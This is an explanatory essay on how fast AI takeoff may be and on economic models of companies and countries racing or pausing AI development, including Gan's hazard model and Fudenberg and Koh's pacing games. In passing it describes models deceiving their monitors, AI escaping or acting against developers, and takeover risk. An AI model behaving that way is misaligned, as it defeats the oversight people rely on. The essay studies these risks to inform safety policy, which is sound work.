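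The newer model treats coding and research taste separately because computing power limits them differently. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about fifteen times as fast, because the coders would be waiting for experiments. Better taste partly overcomes this limit, since a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much from each experiment.

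The speed of the last stages then depends mainly on two numbers. The first, β, measures how hard ideas are to find. A tenfold gain in software efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 10^β. The second, M, measures how much efficiency gains speed up the AI's own research. A tenfold gain speeds it up by a factor of 10^M. Each tenfold gain takes less time than the last if M is greater than β, even with no new chips, and more time if M is smaller.

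The table shows how much this matters if β is 1, the first tenfold gain takes a year, and only research taste improves. Davidson's best guess is a 10,000-fold increase, which equals four tenfold gains.

| Value of M | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Fourth gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | just under 2 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 4 years |
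| 0.7 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 15 years |

Progress is gradual in every row, but a modest change in one number can make the difference between two years and fifteen. Nobody has measured M well. The group estimates it partly by asking people at AI companies how much better the top researchers are than typical ones, and partly from how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields. It estimates β from AI progress since the early 2010s. The forecasters admit that many of their inputs are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less to predict how long takeoff will last than to predict when it will begin.

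In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year, and 60 percent within three years. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent. He raised both figures mainly because it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy.

His median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2085. Over the next few months, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

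By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had again moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. A third forecaster, new to the group, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The group also began accounting for the time a developer needs to train a new model before benefiting from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But the new forecaster thought automated hardware research would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

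All of these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That decade would come from a political decision, whereas Hanson expected his to come from the way economies grow.

Calendar time starts with the first AI systems worth learning from. It has already begun, so it will be longer than any of these takeoff estimates. But the estimates cover the period when AI is strongest and some faults may appear for the first time. A developer that spent three months in every twenty-four on safety would do four and a half months of safety work during Davidson's three-year takeoff, and six weeks during a one-year takeoff. Eighteen months, the length assumed in at least one model of racing between developers, would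 allow nine weeks.

With help from AI, safety researchers could get more done in those weeks, as MacAskill hopes, but they would have to compete for computing power with the people making the next model. Lifland said that the group has a method for forecasting takeoff speed but no comparable one for forecasting whether alignment will succeed.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that developing products and getting people to adopt them are slow, however fast new AI methods are invented. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

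They find similar delays with AI. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers can't learn quickly by letting a system fail. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of careful trials. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

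In a reply, the AI Futures Project argued that the most cautious users don't set the pace. One survey found that 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. In the group's account of takeoff, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few regulations and know how to use their own systems, so they can use a new model for research almost at once. The group expected AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years.

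The forecasters have the stronger argument about control of AI goals. Narayanan and Kapoor say their case holds however fast AI methods improve, because they think the risks come mainly from deployment. But a company that uses a model to design its successor has already deployed it where a hidden fault could do the most damage, and slow adoption in hospitals and factories wouldn't prevent that. Slow adoption does help by delaying the point at which AI controls much machinery or the economy can't run without it.

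If the public uses the strongest systems late and cautiously, it will also be harder to learn from experience, because fewer of the systems' faults will show up in ordinary use. The companies would have to find the rest in-house while working on the next model.

### How much of a lead is enough

A short takeoff could also reduce the safety that comes from having many teams. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one company or country a decisive strategic advantage. He suggested that during the industrial revolution, a technological lead of about thirty years was enough to overpower a rival. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times as fast, the lead needed falls in proportion, to between three years and about four months, and technology companies quite often have leads of that size.

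He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). Leads also shrink when everyone speeds up. If one team has ideas that its rivals would need three years to discover at the old pace, the rivals would need less than four months at ten times that pace.

Kokotajlo compared the teams to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The leading team's head start likewise stays constant if each team relies only on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the gap in time shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year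 one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo's correction supports Hanson's second premise, that teams stay close together, as long as most ideas spread between them. A company that used its best model only in-house and kept the results secret would weaken that premise. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing around 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage. He kept the part of his argument about the lead a team needs, so a gap of only a few months between two companies isn't reassuring in itself, because those months matter more as progress gets faster.

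Lifland now expects the leading companies to stay closer than his group assumed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, because no single company has most of the computing power. He thinks this would narrow the gap between the AI that companies have in-house and what the public can see, and would make it harder for one group to gain control. But he also thinks close competitors that don't trust one another may race harder.

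### How forecasters have done

Hanson's plan to deal with problems as they arise requires some warning of when they will arise, and forecasters have repeatedly had to move their dates earlier. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain. Her median date for human-level AI was 2050, which she later moved to 2040. Davidson, whose model builds on hers, also began with a date of around 2040. But computing power and algorithms improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He had also guessed that investors would recognize the importance of AI in about 2034. Alexander, explaining the model on Astral Codex Ten, already thought that was far too late.

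Surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the latest large survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in 2025. The median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median date for the full automation of human work moved from 2164 to 2116. These answers are rough, since changing the wording of the question can shift them by ten to fifteen years. Still, anyone who had planned around the earlier survey lost thirteen years of expected preparation time in a single year. Sarma and colleagues also report that on Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected wait for AI that passes certain tests of general ability fell from fifty years to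 five.

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the pace described in *AI 2027*. At the end of 2025 it pushed back its forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder by three to five years, mostly because it had improved its model. Within months it brought them forward by more than a year.

These forecasts mostly concern when AI will reach a given level, so their record doesn't directly show how long a takeoff will last. AI could arrive early and then improve slowly if the remaining ideas were hard to find or computing power ran short. Nobody can check a forecast of takeoff length until a takeoff has happened, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts of any kind to test its methods against. The acceleration that several groups have measured since 2025 is some evidence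 for the shorter estimates but can't rule out the longer ones.

Repeated underestimates still matter for a plan that relies on reacting. Suppose a company expects its models to be able to deceive its monitors in two years, and schedules better monitoring for then. If the ability arrives in nine months, the company will spend fifteen months using models that its monitoring can't reliably check. If the ability instead arrives fifteen months late, the monitoring will only have been ready early.

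Hanson's suggested tracking system would have to work quickly to avoid this. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. They add that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Such a warning is useful only if people can respond before the next model replaces the one that prompted it. If a new model appears every four months and a remedy takes a year to develop, three newer models will have appeared by the time the remedy is ready.

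## Models of how much rivalry shortens the time

A developer with no rivals might choose to go more slowly than the takeoff forecasts assume. Several research groups have modeled mathematically how racing against others changes that choice, and one model, from November 2026, gives the difference in months.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

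A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore has no reason to cut its safety to win as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader chooses that maximum, or total safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

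If the two teams are level, neither has a lead to give up, so neither takes precautions. Hanson expects teams to stay close together, which helps stop any one AI from overpowering the rest. But in this model, staying close also removes the lead that would let a team be careful.

The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With this range, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest ability to the highest.

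| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk. Adding teams also raises it, with one exception that Armstrong and colleagues found. When each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams skimp on safety. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win.

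They were more surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, because they can't discover that a rival is close behind. But this result assumes that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a better score only improves a team's chances. They found that knowing everyone's ability is riskier than knowing only one's own if a small lead nearly decides the race. Otherwise, knowing everyone's ability is safer, because rivals often discover that they are far apart and compete less.

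Both models assume the race has a single winner. This fits foom better than it fits Hanson's picture, in which the runner-up still has customers. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so the models describe how dangerous a race is but not by how many months it shortens the time available.

### Why a shared disaster doesn't stop the race

Competitors may not slow down even when they risk a disaster that would ruin all of them. In an invented example, two companies are each worth 100. If either builds a certain AI, there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both worth nothing. If no disaster happens, the company that builds the AI first is worth 200 and the other 50. Even a company certain to build it first would lose on average, because its expected worth falls from 100 to 80. But if one company is going to build it anyway, the other has reason to join the race, because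 it expects to be worth 50 with an even chance of winning and only 20 if it stays out.

A higher or lower chance of disaster wouldn't change this last decision, because disaster reduces the value of racing and of staying out by the same proportion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares moving first with letting its rival move first.

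Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide their resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

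When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

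Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is below the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three firms.

### Gan's model in months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put the race on a calendar. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows several companies from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the first of these milestones to 1 at the second. It rises at the rate

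Ḟ = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

Here *K* is a company's computing power, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it uses for capability research. Because of the square root, four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. φ(*F*) is the help from AI, which makes research ten times as productive at the end of takeoff as at the start.

Safety knowledge, *S*, grows at the rate

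Ṡ = σ × *y*(*s*)

where *s* now means the share of computing power that goes to safety research. At the usual share of 5 percent, *y* is 1 and knowledge grows by σ = 0.086 a month. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, so quadrupling the share makes learning only one and a half times as fast.

Capability and safety knowledge together determine the hazard rate, the chance per month of losing control of AI, given that it hasn't happened yet:

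λ = (*h* + *k*Ḟ)e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of using a model of a given capability for a month, during which it might act against its developer's intentions or escape. The second, *k*Ḟ, is the danger of creating stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability the company adds, so it disappears during a pause, while *h* remains. Both *h* and *k* rise with capability. The factor e^(−*S*) represents how much safety knowledge reduces the danger. A year of learning at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been.

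A company that goes slower therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. If safety research taught people nothing, going slower would only add exposure, and in Gan's model neither racing companies nor companies acting together would choose to slow down.

### How much time a slowdown buys

At full speed, a company spends half its computing power on capability research and takeoff lasts 18 months. Suppose it cuts that share to a quarter. Because of the square root, research slows by 29 percent. If the company had only as much computing power at each stage as it would have had at full speed, takeoff would last about 25 months. But computing power keeps doubling, so a company that has fallen behind schedule has more of it at each stage. In Gan's model, the length of takeoff *T*, in months, follows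 from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)

with *x* in percent. For *x* = 25 the right-hand side is about 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. Giving up half its research computing power has bought the company only four months.

How much companies slow down depends on what they gain by arriving early. In the model, each company has a business with some value, and one company also wins a prize for commercial leadership, which makes up half the industry's total value. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of them all. A one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning the prize from a third to 55 percent.

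Gan then asks how much safety a month of delay must bring before a company will accept it. Companies acting together need only make up for receiving their income a month later, which at the assumed interest rate of 3 percent a year means cutting the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up over the whole takeoff, by 0.25 percent. A company acting alone demands far more, and its threshold is

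*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly interest rate, κ the value of a month's head start in the contest, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is *N* times the joint threshold because a company receives all of its own earlier income but bears only one *N*th of the damage its speed does to the industry. The second term is what it would lose in the contest by arriving later. With three companies, the terms come to 0.75 and 7.5 percent, a threshold of about 8.3 percent.

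When all three race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about two percentage points if they all waited another month, but none of them would gain by waiting.

| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
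| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise the industry's total value. Racing shortens the three companies' time from 69 months under this rule to 18.

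Adding companies makes each one race harder, since each bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to beat. For this result, Gan assumes that a new company brings its own computing power and that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each new company instead adds its own danger, the companies may slow down somewhat as their number grows, but the chance of catastrophe still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that divides fixed resources among more firms. The many rivals that keep any one AI from taking over therefore also leave less time to learn to control AI goals.

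Sharing information could reduce that loss. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each company's research would also change everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each company would weigh the two as the industry as a whole would. Gan finds that companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

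Hanson has long argued that information leaks keep teams close together. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader is most reckless when its rivals are close, because it can still win by going slightly faster. Being close makes teams more cautious only if going faster no longer gives them a lead. In practice, publishing does not remove that advantage, because companies release findings late and keep some private. Complete publication would also help foreign rivals, a point Gan leaves out.

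Extra safety work has a limited effect while companies still gain from moving fast. If every company had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, racing companies would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power away from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with about 4 percent if the same safety work were combined with a common rule limiting their pace. If only one company slowed to that pace, its two rivals would cut their research share only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent.

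### How far to trust the numbers

Three of the main inputs come from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from the AI Futures Project. The example assumes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and that regulation might reduce that chance to about 40 percent. The project's forecasters say they are highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan used the 40 percent figure to work out how productive safety research is by treating the regulation as a 12-month pause, although the AI Futures Project had not described it that way.

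Gan chose how much a head start matters so that three racing companies would take 18 months, so that figure is an assumption rather than a finding. If a head start mattered half as much, they would take 29 months and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, they would take under 15 months.

This fitting also assumes that the companies put the danger at 75 percent. A company that put it much lower would race for a much smaller prize, so some of the speed that Gan attributes to the prize may come from optimism. Without a prize for speed, the model predicts that companies would cut capability research from half their computing power to a third of one percent. It is hard to imagine any existing AI company doing this, which makes it more likely that optimism explains some of the speed.

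Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, again assuming that racing companies take 18 months. The common rule now leaves a 3.8 percent chance of catastrophe, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. By the equation for *T*, takeoff under the rule lasts about 48 months. The contest also accounts for less of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it closes 69 percent of the gap if done before making companies count the full shared danger, and 20 percent if done afterwards. With the original 75 percent danger, the figures were 91 and 39 percent.

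Surveys of AI researchers have put the danger lower still, at 5 to 10 percent. At that level, the companies in Gan's model would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize, because of interest and their small share of the danger. If they acted together, they would still choose to go slower, but only slightly at 5 percent.

Across a wide range of assumed dangers and takeoff lengths, therefore, rivals still go faster than they would choose to go together, and they run a greater risk. The finding that modest cuts in research add little time while computing power grows quickly also holds. The estimate of 51 lost months is much less secure, because it depends on a high assumed danger, a low interest rate, and computing power doubling every six months for nearly six years, which would multiply it about 2,900 times. Nor is 69 months a recommendation, since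 the common rule leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what people outside the industry lose in a catastrophe.

Rivalry may also do the most damage when time is already short. In Gan's model, with the strength of the contest held fixed, if a takeoff would last nine months at the usual research share, the companies put everything they can into research and finish in seven. If it would last 36 months, they put in less than the usual share and take 39. If Hanson is right that the technology itself will make the transition slow, racing is less of a danger than it would be in a fast transition.

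The companies in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep to it, so they can't react when a rival stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms react, and find that competition has a limit if each firm immediately sees when the other has stopped.

### Where the extra months fall

Capability in Gan's model rises without jumps but keeps accelerating. By the end of an 18-month takeoff, it is rising about 28 times as fast as at the start. The first half of the increase takes fifteen months and the second half takes three. Gan assumes three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. The imaginary developer that spends an eighth of its time on safety would spend eleven days of those months on it.

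A common rule hardly lengthens this final stretch. In Gan's equations, the second half of the increase still takes less than four months when the rule extends takeoff from 18 months to 30, and less than five when it extends takeoff to 69 months. Almost all the added time comes while the systems are relatively weak. The AI Futures Project objects to any fixed limit on the share of computing power spent on research for this reason. It would prefer to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and AI can do more of the safety work.

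How companies use the added time matters as much as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model of takeoff to study a company that begins by putting all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts capability research a year late, it can repeat the original 18-month takeoff with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can spend the rest on safety. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is less productive than Gan's main estimate, compared with 47 percent under the common rule with the same 12-month limit on delay. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

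Both policies reduce the danger so much because the equation for λ assumes that remedies learned on weak systems work just as well on strong ones. A month of safety research gives the same protection whether the systems are weak or strong, and the knowledge never goes out of date. At the halfway point of the 69-month takeoff, people have had 49 more months of safety research than in the race, which divides the hazard at that level by about seventy.

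Suppose that is only mostly true, and a fifth of the cumulative hazard at full speed comes from faults that research on weaker systems can't address, like the tenth one in the earlier example. If the rest falls as Gan calculates, the common rule would leave roughly a 28 percent chance of catastrophe after the same 69 months, instead of 6 percent. Gan calls the productivity of safety research the central unknown, and nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of research removes.

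## Models of when rivals would slow down

Real competitors can watch one another and change course, unlike the companies in Gan's racing model, so if one slows down, another might too. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Economists have since modelled when self-interest alone would make rivals wait for safety research.

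### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm's AI goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the distance above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up, because its existing systems are still dangerous.

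In this model, pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed *g*. If *g* is 0.5, they take three years to reach what they could have reached in eighteen months, and safety research keeps up throughout.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at the rate α − β. If both pace, it grows at *g*(α − β). Firms discount future profit at a rate *r*, and danger acts like extra discounting, because a disaster would wipe out everything that came after it. The two courses are worth the following, as multiples of current annual profit:

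- Both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- Both race: 1 / (*r* + λ_eff − (α − β))

Here λ_eff is the effective hazard, the constant yearly danger that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, rising danger does. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the expression it divides by is no larger:

*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ_eff − (α − β)

Cancelling *r* and rearranging gives

λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

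The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down, and the danger they avoid has to be at least as large. For example, if *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2 a year, the threshold for λ_eff is 0.10 a year, or about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster in a year. If racing made profits grow faster, the danger would have to be greater for the firms to slow down.

A firm that slows down alone loses more, because its rival keeps taking its customers. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, it loses (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 a year. Three outcomes are possible, depending on whether the danger is below both losses, between them, or above both.

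When the danger is below 0.10, the only possible outcome is that both firms race. If both were pacing, either could do better by racing ahead. It would face no more danger than if both raced, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm, and it would earn at least as much. At this level of danger, a firm earns more when both race than when both pace.

Between 0.10 and 0.25, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race anyway does better by racing too, because slowing down would give it only a short period of safety before the rival caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down first would lower the leader's value by only 1.5 percent, which is enough to keep both firms racing.

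Above 0.25, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival won't. The leader determines the danger for as long as it leads, so it can reduce the danger somewhat without anyone's cooperation. Pacing is then stable, and racing regardless of what the rival does no longer is.

The table continues the example with a discount rate of 0.25 a year and a danger that stays constant above the threshold. The last column comes from a version of the model with hidden AI systems.

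| Danger per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the firms can sustain | Longest time new models can stay hidden without ruining pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Either | 11 months |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Either | 28 months |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 6.7 | Pacing | No limit |

Whether the firms race or pace therefore depends heavily on how large they believe the danger is. A total risk of 5 to 10 percent, the range in surveys of AI researchers, equals a rate of 0.03 to 0.07 a year over an 18-month takeoff. With these invented profits, firms would race if they believed the survey figures. They would pace if they believed the 75 percent risk that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, which equals a rate of 0.92 a year.

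Rivals would also have to start slowing down early. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader already far above the safety threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. A company that waited until the danger was obvious might no longer have a reason to slow down.

### Hidden models

Firms can also deter each other from racing by threatening to race in response. Each develops AI slowly for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other speeds up. But the threat only works if firms notice a rival speeding up, which can be hard because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them.

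In the version with hidden models, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months and *g* is 0.5, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. If the rival then races too, it can't close that gap, so the firm that cheated keeps earning more until disaster strikes. In the illustration, at a danger of 0.12 a year, a delay of more than eleven months makes cheating worthwhile. The delay matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing attractive.

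Companies might therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside the companies to track it.

### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models firms that can't restart once they stop. In the model, the danger comes only from developing stronger systems and ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop even if its rival had already stopped and further progress would put it ahead. A firm that reaches this point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, so it has no reason to continue.

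The argument also applies to more than two firms, which is encouraging for a world with many teams. But the limit can lie beyond the point where a firm without competitors would stop, and it moves further out the more profits depend on being ahead.

If one firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the firm that stopped falls behind while the rival keeps creating danger for both. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but somewhat past the limit, because each would rather stop second and waits for the other.

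Distrust can prevent rivals from slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, some firms would never stop, whatever the danger, and nobody can tell which ones. If firms have little trust that a rival would stop, even those that would like to stop keep racing, and disaster is certain. With more trust, two willing firms could both stop at an agreed moment or both keep racing. Only when trust is high will a firm stop first and count on its rival to follow.

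Faster detection can at first make stopping harder. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, but the danger is so great that even this chance is worth something. If one unit of time in the model is a year, the two firms can agree to stop when detection takes more than about 28 months on average or less than 7, but not when it takes between 7 and 28.

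This happens because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly, that wait is long and dangerous, so a firm does better to stop at the agreed time. If news travels moderately fast, waiting adds little risk, so both firms wait and neither stops. If news travels very fast, a firm loses little by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow. The reversal occurs only in a narrow range of trust, between about 7 and 12 percent in this example, but it means that slightly better monitoring won't always help rivals that deeply distrust each other.

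The results also change if dangerous systems stay dangerous after development stops and no safety research makes them safer. Firms then respond to how fast the danger is rising, so a high but steady danger won't stop them. It can even prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have little future profit to protect.

### Two countries and a pause

Companies that agreed to slow down might still face a foreign rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are level with each other, both race. In other cases, both would prefer a joint pause but each fears being exploited if it pauses, or the leader pauses while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking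 it. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower, six months behind the leader, to the takeoff model from Gan's work on racing companies. The follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader's companies kept to the common rule that stretched takeoff to 69 months, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. The slowest constant pace that keeps the leader ahead makes takeoff last 47 months. At that pace, with the usual amount of safety research, the model gives a 72 percent chance of catastrophe worldwide, mostly because the follower is still racing.

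Both countries could instead pause capability research and continue safety research. In Gan's model, a joint 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. This result assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, even a 24-month pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

A country that pauses needs time to respond if the other country secretly continues. At first, the follower would need twelve months to catch up with a paused leader, twice its original lag, because it has fewer ideas left to copy as the gap closes. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started after a one-year pause, and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause, even though neither country's known AI would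 have improved.

Gan then asks how long the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his example, a pause that holds is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it, and an open race is worth 1 to each. If a country catches the other in time, it resumes development and the open race begins. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if its chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent.

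As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more monitoring. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. Under Gan's assumptions, the cost passes that limit once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The pause would then no longer be worthwhile, even though both countries had joined it willingly.

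Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause viable until at least month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would make the pause more valuable to both, and it could then last until month 25.5.

A pause is harder to sustain between closely matched rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement to hold at the cost Gan assumes. So if rivals stay as close as Hanson expects, each side has less time to catch the other cheating.

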